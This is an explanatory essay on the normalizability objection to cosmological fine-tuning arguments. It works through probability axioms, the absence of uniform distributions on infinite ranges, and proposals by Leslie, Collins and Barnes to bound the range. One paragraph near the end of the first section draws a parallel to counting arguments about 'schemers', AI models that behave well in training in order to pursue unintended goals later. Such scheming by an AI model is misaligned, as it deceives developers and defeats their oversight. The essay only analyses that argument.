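# The normalizability objection to cosmological fine-tuning arguments and its parallel in counting AI goals

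## What does the fine-tuning argument claim, and what does a probability require?

Fine-tuning arguments begin with the constants of physics, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of forces. The Standard Model of particle physics and the general theory of relativity don't determine the values of these constants, so physicists have to measure them. Many physicists hold that life could not exist if some of the constants had been slightly different. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, Simon Friederich uses the term "fine-tuning" for any case in which a phenomenon depends on a value lying within a very narrow range, whether or not anybody did the tuning.

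The masses of the proton and the neutron, the two particles that make up atomic nuclei, give a fairly clean example. The neutron is slightly heavier. Landsman (2015) explains in *The Fine-Tuning Argument* that if it were not heavier, protons would fall apart and there would be no chemistry as we know it. If it were much heavier, the reaction between two protons that begins nuclear fusion would run in the wrong direction, and stars like the Sun would not exist. Landsman puts the precision that life needs here at about 10%. The values of a constant compatible with life form its life-permitting range.

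Researchers disagree about how narrow these ranges are. Friederich reports that the physicist Fred Adams, in a 2019 review, found the habitable range of parameters quite considerable, while the cosmologist Luke Barnes, looking at studies that vary several constants at once, concluded that the life-permitting region is probably very small.

People who think the narrowness needs explaining usually choose one of two explanations, which Bostrom (2002), in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, calls the design hypothesis and the ensemble hypothesis. The design hypothesis is that some purposeful being or principle selected the properties of our universe. The ensemble hypothesis is that a great many universes exist with different constants (a multiverse). On this hypothesis, it is unsurprising that we find ourselves in a universe that permits life, since observers can only live in such universes. Landsman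 accepts neither hypothesis. He thinks that life has adapted to the universe and that the tuning needs no special explanation.

### The argument in steps

Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, set out the design version in five steps. Slightly reworded, they run:

1. A universe that contains carbon-based life must have laws and boundary conditions (its state shortly after the Big Bang, for instance) much like the actual ones.
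2. Our universe does contain carbon-based life.
3. Therefore the universe as we find it is improbable.
4. The best explanation of this improbable fact is that some intelligence created the universe.
5. Therefore a universe-creating intelligence exists.

Colyvan and colleagues accept the physics in step 1, and nobody disputes step 2. They object to the inference to step 3, from "life needs a narrow range" to "a life-permitting universe is improbable". A multiverse theorist who starts from the improbability of our universe needs the same inference and disagrees with the theist only after making it.

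Neither of the premises mentions probability, so a defender has to bring it in. Colyvan and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as follows. Suppose that a constant *k* has the actual value *v*, and that life requires *k* to lie between *v* − δ and *v* + ε, where δ and ε are small. The constant could have had some other value. (If it could not, the probability of the actual value is one and nothing needs explaining.) The life-permitting range is tiny compared with all the values *k* might have taken, which form the comparison range. Since nothing explains why *k* has the value *v*, all the possible values should count as equally likely. Hence the probability that *k* would have a life-permitting value was tiny. Most of the difficulties concern how to choose the comparison range, and what "tiny" and "equally likely" mean once it is chosen.

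### Probabilities and measures

The standard mathematical account of probability goes back to the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who published his axioms in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives them for a set Ω of all possible outcomes and a function *P* that assigns numbers to the subsets of Ω, or at least to a suitable collection of them:

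- *P*(A) is never negative.
- *P*(Ω) = 1.
- If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are mutually exclusive, then the probability that one of them happens is *P*(A₁) + *P*(A₂) + *P*(A₃) + …, even when the list has no end.

The last of these is countable additivity. For a die, the weaker version for finite lists, finite additivity, is enough. If each face has probability 1/6, an even number has probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6, or one half. Infinite lists come in with continuous quantities. Suppose a dart lands somewhere on a strip one metre long and is equally likely to land on any two stretches of the same length. The strip is cut into its left half, then the left half of what remains, and so on forever. The pieces have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and these add up to one, as they should, because together the pieces make up the whole strip (apart from the end point).

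Kolmogorov described the restriction to countably additive models as arbitrary, and philosophers still disagree about whether rational degrees of belief have to respect it. The requirement that the total be one looks more like a convention, since we could have used 100 instead. But the encyclopedia points out that it is not trivial for probabilities to have a maximum at all, since lengths and volumes have none.

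Length and probability are both measures, which are rules that assign sizes to sets of possibilities. *Measure Theory*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes for a 2019 course on paradox and infinity, identifies additivity as their common feature. If two line segments lie side by side without overlapping, their combined length is the sum of their lengths, and mass behaves the same way. The interval from *a* to *b* has length *b* − *a*, and exactly one countably additive measure, called Lebesgue measure, extends this rule to the more complicated sets built from intervals. Moving a set along the line does not change its Lebesgue measure.

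Dividing a length by the total length turns it into a probability. The stretch between 20 and 30 centimetres covers 10 of the strip's 100 centimetres, so this method gives the dart a probability of 1/10 of landing there. A distribution that gives equal probability to sets of equal size is called uniform. The division works whenever the total is finite and above zero, and a measure with such a total is called normalizable.

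But the axioms give no reason to prefer the uniform distribution. The MIT notes describe how to pick a uniformly distributed random number between 0 and 1 by tossing a fair coin once for each natural number, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and reading the result as the digits of a binary fraction. Taking the square root of that fraction gives another random number between 0 and 1, whose probabilities also obey every axiom but are concentrated towards the upper end. The square root is at most 1/2 only when the fraction is at most 1/4, so the lower half of the interval has probability 1/4 instead of 1/2.

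A single point has length zero, so under the uniform distribution the dart has probability zero of hitting any particular point, and yet it hits one. Colyvan and colleagues count this among the unresolved paradoxes of probability theory. Hawthorne and Isaacs (2017), who defend the fine-tuning argument, reply in *Misapprehensions about the Fine-Tuning Argument* that an event of probability zero need not be impossible. They also note that because our instruments have limited precision, we learn only that a constant lies in some short interval, which can have a probability above zero.

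### Why counting the points does not work

The life-permitting range contains as many values as the comparison range, even though it is shorter. Two sets have equally many members if one can pair off their members with none left over, and one can pair off the numbers between −1 and 1 with all the real numbers. One rule that does this sends each *x* to *x*/(1 − *x*²). It sends 0 to 0, 0.9 to about 4.7 and 0.99 to about 50. As *x* approaches 1, the result grows without limit, and the negative numbers mirror this. Each real number is paired with exactly one *x*. A similar rule works for any interval, however short.

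So there are as many life-permitting values as there are values in total, and Colyvan and colleagues remark that comparing these numbers would make the relevant probability appear to be one. They call this misguided. The left-hand centimetre of the strip contains as many points as the whole metre, but the dart is not sure to land there. The relevant comparison is between the measures of the two sets, and for the values of a constant the natural measure to try is length.

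The length of an interval depends on units, so, as Colyvan and colleagues observe, a change of scale can make an interval that seems small look as large as one likes. Physicists partly avoid this problem by working with quantities that have no units. The mass of the electron is a different number in grams and in kilograms, but the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's is about 0.000545 in any system. According to Colyvan and colleagues, carbon would not be stable if that ratio differed by more than a few percent from its actual value. But a few percent of 0.000545 is large or small only in comparison with something else. If the comparison range is finite, dividing the length of the interval by the length of the range gives a fraction that no change of units affects.

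### Equal weight for equal possibilities

The axioms of probability let us calculate some probabilities from others, but they give almost no guidance on where the first ones come from. For dice, we can rely on experience and some knowledge of the mechanics. We have no such record of universes, and on the usual understanding of physical possibility, the actual constants are the only physically possible ones, so the physical probability that they have their actual values is trivially one. For this reason, Friederich explains, recent defenders of the argument often mean an epistemic probability, which measures how strongly a reasonable person should expect life-permitting constants after setting aside the knowledge that life exists.

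The traditional way to fill the gap is the principle of indifference. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in 1921 and criticized it, took it to mean that alternatives are equally probable relative to what we know if we know of no reason to predict one over another. If we know only that a die has six faces, the principle gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we know only that a dart hit the strip, the principle gives the uniform distribution.

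The die case is easier than the dart case, because a die has six faces however one describes it, while a continuous quantity can be described in more than one way. Let *y* be the number that comes out of the two coin-tossing procedures. Someone who knows only that *y* lies between 0 and 1 might spread probability evenly over the values of *y*, which gives a probability of 1/2 that *y* is at most 1/2. But *y*² also lies between 0 and 1, and spreading probability evenly over its values instead gives a probability of 1/4 that *y* is at most 1/2. The constants of physics raise the same problem. Hawthorne and Isaacs mention that physicists choose by convention between the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's and the inverse ratio, and equal intervals of one do not correspond to equal intervals of the other.

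The principle of indifference may also be circular. If "no reason for predicting one of them over another" means that the evidence is evenly balanced, it is hard to say what that balance is without already using probabilities. Hawthorne and Isaacs reject indifference reasoning about the constants even over finite ranges and look to physics for the probabilities. So there are grounds for objecting to the principle that don't depend on infinity.

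### Comparing chance with design

Even if the improbability in step 3 were established, it would not by itself support a designer, because improbable things happen all the time. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, but we do not look for an explanation each time somebody tosses a coin twenty times. An improbable outcome counts as evidence when it would have been much less improbable under a rival hypothesis.

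Statisticians express this with likelihoods, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The University of Notre Dame's *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, a set of teaching slides, illustrates the idea with a jar that is equally likely to hold 10 or 1,000 numbered ping-pong balls. A ball drawn at random is number 3. The probability of this draw is 1/10 if the jar holds 10 balls and 1/1,000 if it holds 1,000, so the draw favours the 10-ball hypothesis by a factor of 100. The odds were even before the draw, so they are now 100 to 1, and the probability that the jar holds 10 balls is about 99%.

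The rule behind this is Bayes' theorem. The probability of one thing given another is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the thing given, provided that the latter is above zero. Write *D* for the hypothesis that there is a designer, ¬*D* for its denial and *R* for the observation that the constants are right for life. Then *P*(*D* | *R*), the probability of a designer given that observation, is *P*(*R* | *D*) × *P*(*D*) / *P*(*R*), and the same holds with ¬*D* in place of *D*. Dividing one by the other removes *P*(*R*) and leaves

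*P*(*D* | *R*) / *P*(¬*D* | *R*) = (*P*(*R* | *D*) / *P*(*R* | ¬*D*)) × (*P*(*D*) / *P*(¬*D*)).

The odds after the observation are the ratio of the likelihoods times the odds before it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of life-permitting constants is 10⁻³⁰ without a designer and one in a billion with one. The ratio of the likelihoods is then 10²¹, so a person who started at a million to one against a designer would end up at 10¹⁵ to one in favour. Friederich reports that the philosopher Michael Rota thinks the argument is strong even if the probability that a designer would make the universe fit for life is as low as one in a billion.

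Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, doubts that we can estimate that probability, because we know how human designers behave but nothing about cosmic ones. The normalizability objection instead concerns *P*(*R* | ¬*D*), the probability of life-permitting constants if there is no designer. Step 3 claims that this probability is small. To show that, a defender needs a probability distribution over the comparison range that puts very little probability on the life-permitting part. If the range is finite and the distribution uniform, the probability is the length of the life-permitting part divided by the length of the whole range. But Colyvan and colleagues begin with the whole real line as the comparison range, arguing that any real number is a logically possible value of a constant. No uniform distribution over an infinitely long line satisfies the probability axioms.

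A similar step, from "more of them" to "more probable", appears in an argument about schemers, which are AI models that behave well in training as a means of later pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The premise is that far more possible goals would make a model a schemer than would not, and the conclusion is that training will probably, or quite possibly, produce one. Possible goals may also be infinite in number, which raises the questions of what "more" means here and whether any probability follows from it.

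## Why can no uniform probability cover an infinite range, and what does that do to the argument?

Suppose that a constant *K* could have had any positive value and that nothing favours one value over another. To express this as a probability, we would need a uniform distribution over the half-line (0, ∞). Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives a short proof that no such distribution exists:

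1. Cut the half-line into the unit intervals (0, 1], (1, 2], (2, 3] and so on. A round bracket leaves out the end point and a square bracket includes it, so the pieces do not overlap and leave no gaps.
2. All these intervals have length 1, so they all have the same probability, *p*.
3. *K* is certain to lie in one of them. By countable additivity, therefore, *p* + *p* + *p* + … = 1.
4. If *p* is zero, the sum is 0. If *p* is above zero, the sum is infinite. No value of *p* makes it 1.

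If *p* were one in a million, the first two million intervals would have a combined probability of 2, but no probability can exceed 1. Any smaller positive *p* leads to the same contradiction with more intervals, so finite additivity is enough to rule out every *p* above zero. Ruling out *p* = 0 requires countable additivity, because any finite number of intervals can have probability zero without contradiction.

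Longer intervals do not help, and the same proof works for the whole real line. It also shows that a lottery with one ticket for every whole number cannot give each ticket the same chance. No uniform distribution over the positive numbers exists, so, as Pruss stresses, the problem does not come from our ignorance about *K*.

An infinite range can have a probability distribution if the weights are unequal. We could give the first unit interval a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and the total would be one. But then *K* would have about a 99.9% chance of being 10 or less, and we supposed that nothing favours small values over large ones.

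### McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup's objection

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, use this result to object to the fine-tuning argument. They treat each possible universe as a point in a space with one axis for every constant, each running over the positive numbers. The life-permitting universes occupy a small ball of finite volume, while the whole space has infinite volume. The proof for the half-line also works for this space, with unit cubes in place of unit intervals. They conclude that narrow life-permitting ranges "do not yield a probability at all", because the measure is not normalizable.

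A defender could give up equal weights, as in the distribution that halves at every step. McGrew and colleagues reply that there are infinitely many such distributions. Some put almost all the probability inside the ball, which would make a life-permitting universe practically inevitable, while others make the ball's probability as small as one likes. Any choice favours some regions over others, and they think this bias is hard to justify when we are only trying to represent the bare possibilities.

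Such a choice is easy to make without noticing. Pruss points out that we could rewrite a law containing *K* in terms of *C* = e^(−*K*), which always lies between 0 and 1, so a uniform distribution over *C* obeys all the axioms. If life needs *K* to lie between 8.0 and 20.2, this distribution gives life-permitting values a probability of about 0.03%. But we could equally well use e^(−*K*/13), which also lies between 0 and 1, and a uniform distribution over that quantity gives 33%. (The percentages and the second rewriting are additions to Pruss's example.) Pruss says he does not know how to solve this problem, though he thinks some intuition about which form of a law is simpler might help.

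Everyday analogies make the argument look safer than it is. One story is about catching a fish 23.2576 inches long, and the philosopher John Leslie, a prominent defender of the argument, compares fine-tuning to hitting a bull's-eye. McGrew and colleagues agree that we have reasonable expectations in such cases, but they say these come from experience. We know that fish vary widely in length and that very few come within one part in a million of any particular length. We also know that an unskilled thrower is about as likely to hit one part of a dartboard as another of the same area, but we have no comparable data about universes.

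The philosopher Rob Koons told them that this is too fussy, since we can see without any philosophical criterion that a distribution is unreasonable if it makes life-permitting constants unsurprising. They answer that reasonable people have conflicting intuitions about this, and that an argument meant to compel disbelief in a chance origin becomes "effectively forceless" if it rests on such intuitions. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine‑Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, disagrees. He thinks that theory and evidence narrow down the plausible subjective probabilities, and that various plausible ones make fine-tuning by chance extremely unlikely. If he is right, the defender has to get these constraints from physics, because they don't follow from the narrowness of the life-permitting range.

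The objection does not apply to every argument from the conditions for life. McGrew and colleagues exempt arguments from the suitability of the Earth, which depend on the probability that a randomly selected star has a planet with the right mass, axial tilt and so on. Astronomers could in principle estimate that probability from data about other stars, without the principle of indifference.

### Letting the range grow

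Pruss supposes that a constant *K* has an actual value of 12.4 and that life is possible only if *K* lies between 8.0 and 20.2. The laws of physics in his example make sense for any positive *K* and do not favour any value. If *K* had to be below 1,000, it could have a uniform distribution, and the probability of the life-permitting range would be 12.2/1,000, or 1.22%. If the bound were 1,000,000, the probability would be 0.00122%. For any bound *L* above 20.2, it is 12.2/*L*, which approaches zero as *L* grows.

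One way to deal with the infinite range is to take the share of (0, *L*) that a set of values occupies, let *L* grow without bound, and treat the limit as the set's probability. The life-permitting range then has probability zero.

The resulting numbers do not satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, because every unit interval gets zero while the half-line as a whole gets one, which violates countable additivity. Some sets also get no number at all. One example is the set of values from 1 to 10, from 100 to 1,000, from 10,000 to 100,000 and so on. As *L* grows, this set's share of (0, *L*) keeps swinging between about 9% and about 91%, so it has no limit.

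A defender might accept these defects, but Pruss credits McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup with a further objection that applies even then. Suppose physicists had found that life needs *K* to lie between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰. Nobody would have been amazed by this, or impressed by a design argument based on it (a coarse-tuning argument). Yet the limiting procedure gives this enormous range a probability of zero too. If a probability of zero supports a designer when the range is (8.0, 20.2), it supports one equally when the range is (10⁻¹⁰, 10¹⁰). So if the coarse-tuning argument is bad, a fine-tuning argument that relies on the limit is bad as well.

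| Upper bound on *K* | Probability of (8.0, 20.2) | Probability of (10⁻¹⁰, 10¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0122 | almost 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000122 | almost 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.22 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.22 × 10⁻⁹⁹ | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| limit as the bound grows | 0 | 0 |

At every bound beyond 10¹⁰, the narrow range is about 820 million times less probable than the wide one. As the bound goes to infinity, both probabilities go to zero and this difference is lost. The argument then depends only on the life-permitting range being finite, and physicists' calculations of how narrow it is add nothing.

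Fumagalli, citing Elliott Sober, argues that narrowness affects how strongly the evidence counts against chance, and that no precise line separates ranges that are narrow enough from ranges that are too wide. The table supports this for finite bounds. For an unbounded range, we would need a way to compare two life-permitting ranges that both have probability zero. Pruss instead defends the coarse-tuning argument, a position that requires changing the rules of probability.

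### No probability, or a probability of zero?

McGrew and colleagues conclude that the probability of life-permitting constants without a designer is undefined, whereas the limiting procedure makes it zero. Accounts of the debate tend to conflate these two conclusions. Barnes (2020), for example, attributes to both McGrew and colleagues and Colyvan and colleagues the view that we cannot calculate the relevant probabilities. But Colyvan and colleagues mostly argue that the probability is zero, or else infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

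They say that standard probability theory gives zero when we compare a set of finite measure with an infinite range. This is a mistake under Kolmogorov's axioms. If every unit interval had probability zero, countable additivity would give the whole half-line probability zero, but its probability must be one because *K* lies somewhere in it. A finite length is a vanishing fraction of an infinite one, but that fraction is not a probability in Kolmogorov's sense.

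If the probability is undefined, a defender cannot say that a life-permitting universe was improbable, and a critic cannot say that it was to be expected. The likelihood ratio has no value, so we cannot use Bayes' theorem to update the odds. If the probability is zero, the defender gets the improbability in step 3, but coarse-tuned universes are equally improbable.

A critic therefore can't use both conclusions against the same version of the argument. They work better as a dilemma. A defender who keeps countable additivity can't assign a uniform probability over the infinite range, while one who gives it up and uses the limit instead gets the same probability for every finite range, however narrow or wide.

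### A probability that is too low

Colyvan and colleagues complain that the probability of life-permitting constants is "too low". A range that extends 10¹⁰ on either side of the actual value has probability zero, just as a tiny range does. If events of probability zero cannot happen, the argument implies that life-permitting universes are impossible, when it was meant to show only that they are improbable. Colyvan and colleagues grant that the fault may lie with probability theory, which has similar trouble with infinite lotteries. They still think that anyone who makes the argument has to show that the probability is low by a method that does not also imply that we cannot exist.

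Hawthorne and Isaacs reply that an event of probability zero need not be impossible. Colyvan and colleagues anticipated this reply and do not think it helps. Every finite interval has probability zero, so the defender has to explain why the life-permitting one is more improbable than the others. The defender can point out that it is less probable than its complement, the set of all other values, which has probability one. Colyvan and colleagues accept this, but it is equally true of any finite interval.

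They also argue that a zero probability blocks the next step. Bayes' theorem divides by *P*(*R*), so if *P*(*R*) is zero, *P*(*D* | *R*) is undefined. No hypothesis can raise the probability of a fine-tuned universe either, because Bayesian updating leaves a probability of zero at zero.

How strong this is depends on which probability is zero. The uniform distribution describes what to expect if nobody chose the constants, so a defender could say that it tells us only about *P*(*R* | ¬*D*). The overall probability of life-permitting constants is

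*P*(*R*) = *P*(*R* | *D*) × *P*(*D*) + *P*(*R* | ¬*D*) × *P*(¬*D*).

In the earlier invented example, the odds against a designer are a million to one, and the chance that a designer would make the constants right for life is one in a billion. If we ignore the multiverse and set *P*(*R* | ¬*D*) to zero, the second term in the denominator of Bayes' theorem vanishes. The first is still about 10⁻¹⁵, so we are not dividing by zero, and the theorem gives *P*(*D* | *R*) = 1.

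So the defender can escape the charge that updating is impossible, but the result is hard to believe. Anyone who gave a life-making designer any probability above zero would have to become certain that one exists, even if the life-permitting range were 10¹⁰ units wide. I think this is a more serious problem for the defender than the division by zero.

Some defenders try to avoid exact figures by saying they need only show that a designer is more probable than not, given the evidence. Colyvan and colleagues answer that comparing *P*(*D* | *R*) with *P*(¬*D* | *R*) still requires Bayes' theorem, so a *P*(*R*) of zero causes the same trouble. Other defenders drop probability and claim only that the universe as we find it requires explanation. Colyvan and colleagues ask why we should believe this, if not because we think such a universe improbable.

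### Would the objection rule out any evidence of design?

Some discoveries surely would be evidence of a designer. In response to objections sent by the philosopher Bruce Langtry, Colyvan and colleagues imagine finding the words "made by God" carved in English on every planet, or hearing a great voice from the sky explain in detail how God made everything. If their reasoning about the constants is sound, similar reasoning gives the carvings and the voice a probability of zero, and nobody could base a design argument on them. The objection therefore looks too strong, since it would discount even this evidence.

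Their main answer is that the defender of the fine-tuning argument bears the burden of proof. The defender uses probability theory to infer a designer from the constants, and so undermines the argument by adding that probability theory is of little use here. Even if the objection is too strong, that does not make the fine-tuning argument a good one.

This is a fair answer to someone who presents the fine-tuning argument as a rigorous calculation. It is less convincing against someone who thinks the carved planets show that evidence can support a hypothesis without a normalizable measure. Most people would accept the carvings as evidence without asking which range of possible planetary surfaces to compare them with. Colyvan and colleagues partly address this point. At least one of them would be content to call all design arguments bad, but they concede that they have not shown that all are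 bad. They claim only that the comparison range cannot be the whole real line, and they allow that carvings and voices might have low but non-zero probabilities on a better-chosen range.

McGrew and colleagues' remarks about planets suggest a simpler answer. The carvings would be inside the universe, where we have seen a great deal of unmarked rock and know how inscriptions come about. We could call them improbable on those grounds, without spreading equal weight over an infinite range. This would not work for a message in the constants themselves. McGrew and colleagues mention Leslie's suggestion of a case in which the ratio of two constants encodes a detailed message, and they acknowledge that an argument from it may also escape the normalizability problem. They leave the question open because nobody has seriously claimed that the constants contain a message.

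Fumagalli argues that similar worries about normalizability and arbitrary distributions arise for much work in cosmology and statistical mechanics. He therefore regards them as open problems in epistemology and probability theory, not as sufficient reason to reject fine-tuning arguments. The comparison with statistical mechanics is only partly reassuring, because physicists can test their choice of measure there against the behaviour of gases and other systems but have no such test for a measure over possible constants.

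### Choosing a finite range

The obvious remedy is a finite range, but Colyvan and colleagues doubt that any familiar notion of possibility provides one. Logical possibility allows a constant to take any real value, and conceptual possibility seems to as well, while physical possibility, as usually understood, allows only the actual value. The defender of the fine-tuning argument needs a range in between, large enough to make the life-permitting range look small but not so large that the probability of the life-permitting range falls to zero.

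The probability that Pruss's constant *K* permits life depends heavily on the range chosen. It is 49% if *K* could have been anything up to 25, and 1.22% if it could have been anything up to 1,000. Colyvan and colleagues conclude that the defender has to pick the range by hand, and they joke that the choice itself needs to be fine-tuned.

Leslie argues that we can ignore values far from the actual ones. He compares the case to a bullet that hits a lone fly on a wall, with a large empty area around it. The hit suggests a marksman, even if flies cover other parts of the wall so thickly that any bullet landing there would hit one. Colyvan and colleagues object that he has not said how large the local area around the actual values is, and that they see no way to specify it without begging the question. McGrew and colleagues grant that there is a good practical reason to discuss only the universes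 our theories equip us to discuss. But they want a reason to think these are the right universes to base a probability on, and they say nobody has yet given a convincing one.

Colyvan and colleagues leave one way to avoid the normalizability problem. The laws of physics might limit the values that some constants can take and assign probabilities to the values within those limits.

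## Can physics limit the range without an arbitrary choice?

Physicists never study the whole infinite range of a constant. They work out what would follow from values near the actual one, and at extreme values their theories stop working. Several defenders of the fine-tuning argument have tried to use these limits to define a finite comparison range, which would allow a uniform distribution without changing the axioms of probability. They then have to explain why the range ends where it does and why probability should be spread evenly within it.

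### Leslie's local area

The philosopher of religion Craig (2023), in *A Fatal Objection to the Fine-Tuning Argument?*, quotes Leslie's 1989 book *Universes* on why Leslie uses the comparison with a lone fly on an empty stretch of wall. Whether a bullet hits the fly depends very sensitively on the rifle's direction, even if there are other flies further away. Leslie infers that we need only consider "a local area of possible universes", such as those in which gravity is slightly stronger or weaker. He claims only that fairly minor changes to the familiar forces would have left the universe lifeless, so he does not have to claim that life is possible only within certain narrow ranges.

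Adding numbers to the story shows what it assumes. Suppose the wall has room for a million flies. The empty stretch covers 10,000 of these places and holds only the lone fly, while each of the other 990,000 places has a fly. A bullet fired at random has a one in a million chance of hitting the lone fly. A perfect marksman who picks any fly on the wall at random has a one in 990,001 chance, which is almost the same, so the hit is hardly any evidence for this marksman. It is strong evidence for a marksman who prefers isolated flies. It is also strong evidence for either marksman if we knew beforehand that the bullet would land in the empty stretch, because a random shot would then hit the fly one time in 10,000 and the marksman would hit it every time.

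In the analogy, the lone fly is the life-permitting range around the actual values, and the crowded parts of the wall are distant values that may also permit life. We can ignore the distant values if the constants would lie near their actual values whether or not anybody designed them. Leslie's story gives no reason to think they would. A designer who wanted life, and had no preference among life-permitting universes, would resemble the marksman who picks any fly.

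The story suggests a boundary, since the empty stretch ends where the other flies begin. But if there are no other flies, the empty stretch has no end, and the wall may be infinite. Craig thinks that on an infinite wall the hit would need an explanation however large the empty area was. However, a bullet cannot be equally likely to land on every equal-sized part of an infinite wall, for the same reason that the half-line has no uniform distribution. This version of the story therefore brings back the normalizability problem.

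### Collins's illuminated range

In a 2009 essay that Craig quotes, the philosopher Robin Collins compares the life-permitting range only with the values for which we can determine whether they permit life. He calls these the epistemically illuminated range. Physicists can work out the consequences of only a limited range of values, so the comparison range is finite. Collins's rule also determines the size of that range, which Colyvan and colleagues complained that Leslie had not done.

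Collins defends the restriction as ordinary scientific practice. Researchers who test the long-term effects of a vitamin often recruit doctors and nurses at particular hospitals because they can reliably follow these people for years. The researchers can legitimately assume that doctors and nurses don't differ from everyone else in a way that matters, as long as they have no reason to think otherwise. Collins argues that we may likewise judge from the values we can study if we have no reason to think them unrepresentative.

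But physicists chose which values to examine by starting from the actual ones and working outwards. Barnes, in *A Reasonable Little Question*, considers a similar worry, that looking only at universes with our laws might give a biased sample. He replies that the search began near a universe known to contain life, like a search for bears that begins where somebody has just seen one. If anything, such a sample should contain too many life-permitting universes. If the same holds for the constants, the bias works against the defender of the fine-tuning argument.

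This is a good answer if there is a true proportion that the sample could overestimate. A finite number of people might take a vitamin, and it helps some fraction of them. An infinite range of equally weighted values has no such fraction except a limiting one, which makes every finite range equally improbable.

The illuminated range also grows as knowledge grows. Pruss's constant *K* permits life between 8.0 and 20.2. Suppose physicists can determine whether life is possible for every value up to 100. The life-permitting range then has a probability of 12.2%. Years later, a better theory lets them extend this to 10,000, and they find that none of the new values permit life. The probability falls to 0.122%, and the evidence against chance becomes a hundred times stronger, although neither *K* nor the range that permits life has changed. Larger vitamin trials bring the estimate closer to a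 fixed number, but here every extension that finds no life lowers the probability, with no limit above zero.

A defender can reply that epistemic probabilities should change as we learn, and we have learned that the new values don't permit life. This is true for someone who had thought that a value such as 5,000 might well permit life. They should now be more impressed by how rare life-permitting values are. But they were already counting 5,000 among the possibilities, so their comparison range was never the illuminated one.

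According to Craig, Collins also thinks that narrow life-permitting ranges impress us because we already have the illuminated range vaguely in mind. This plausibly explains why fine-tuning seems more striking than coarse-tuning, but it does not show that the illuminated range is the right one to use.

### Barnes's Planck-scale bound

Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, derives the limits on a constant's range from physical theories. On his account, a fundamental constant does not exist apart from a theory. An experimenter can watch two lead weights twist a wire without knowing any theory of gravity, but needs Newton's theory to combine the readings into the gravitational constant *G*. The possible values of a constant are therefore those at which its theory still makes sense.

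We can give *G* any positive value by changing our units, so asking for its probability distribution makes no sense until we fix the units. Barnes uses Planck units, in which *G*, the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant (which sets the scale of quantum effects) all equal one. It then makes no sense to vary these three, but changing any other constant makes a real difference to the universe. The unit of mass is the Planck mass, about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms, which is enormous for a single particle.

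The standard theories of particle physics and cosmology contain 31 constants. Barnes traces all but two of those that have units back to pure numbers. The exceptions are the Higgs vacuum expectation value, *v*, which sets the scale of the masses of elementary particles, and the cosmological constant, which he expresses as an energy density of empty space, *ρ*.

The upper bound comes from comparing two lengths. General relativity gives every mass a radius within which it would be a black hole, and this radius grows with the mass. Quantum theory gives every particle a characteristic size, which shrinks as the mass grows. The two lengths meet near the Planck mass, and together these theories imply that a heavier particle would be a black hole. Barnes argues that we cannot trust our present theories beyond this mass, because describing such a particle would require a quantum theory of gravity,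 which we do not have. He does not think the particle would actually be a black hole. This limits *v* to between zero and the Planck mass, and *ρ* to between minus and plus the Planck density, the unit of density in the same system.

The life-permitting limits, as fractions of the Planck values, are as follows.

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| *v*² / (Planck mass)² | 6 × 10⁻³⁵; below it, hydrogen is unstable because protons capture their electrons | 10⁻³³; above it, no atomic nuclei hold together |
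| *ρ* / Planck density | −10⁻⁹⁰; below it, the universe soon collapses again | 10⁻¹¹⁰ in the 2017 preprint, 10⁻⁹⁰ in the later article; above it, no structure forms |

Barnes gives equal weight to every value of *v*² and *ρ* in these ranges. The life-permitting part of the Higgs range then has a probability of 10⁻³³ − 6 × 10⁻³⁵, or roughly 10⁻³³. The later limits on the cosmological constant leave an interval 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ wide in a range 2 wide, so its probability is 10⁻⁹⁰. Using the lower of the two upper limits would halve this, which doesn't matter for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

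The preprint contains some slips, which we can check against the later article. One passage has a universe at the lower limit for *ρ* collapsing after one minute, and another has it collapsing after one second. *A Reasonable Little Question* gives one second, and a rough calculation with the standard equation for cosmic expansion gives about half a minute. All three times are far too short for life. The preprint also reverses the condition for the loss of all nuclei, giving it as *v*² below 10⁻³³. In our universe *v*² is about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, so this condition would leave it with no nuclei. The later article has "above". It also corrects the upper limit on *v*, which the preprint gives as the fourth power of the Planck mass, and adds the negative half of the range for *ρ*. None of these slips affects the two probabilities.

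Barnes then multiplies the results, treating the constants as independent. The Higgs value and the cosmological constant together give 10⁻¹²³. The numbers that fix the masses of the electron and the two quarks in ordinary matter contribute another factor of 10⁻¹³, which brings the probability of a life-permitting universe to 10⁻¹³⁶ if there is no designer.

### A limit on the constants or on our theories?

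Barnes says in one passage of the preprint that our theories "cannot be trusted" beyond the Planck scale, and in another that the constant "ceases to be possible" where its theory ceases to be coherent. The second claim is much stronger. Physicists cannot calculate what a particle of ten Planck masses would do, but that is no reason to think that such a particle could not have existed. Without the stronger claim, the Planck scale marks the limit of what we can calculate, and Barnes's proposal is close to Collins's.

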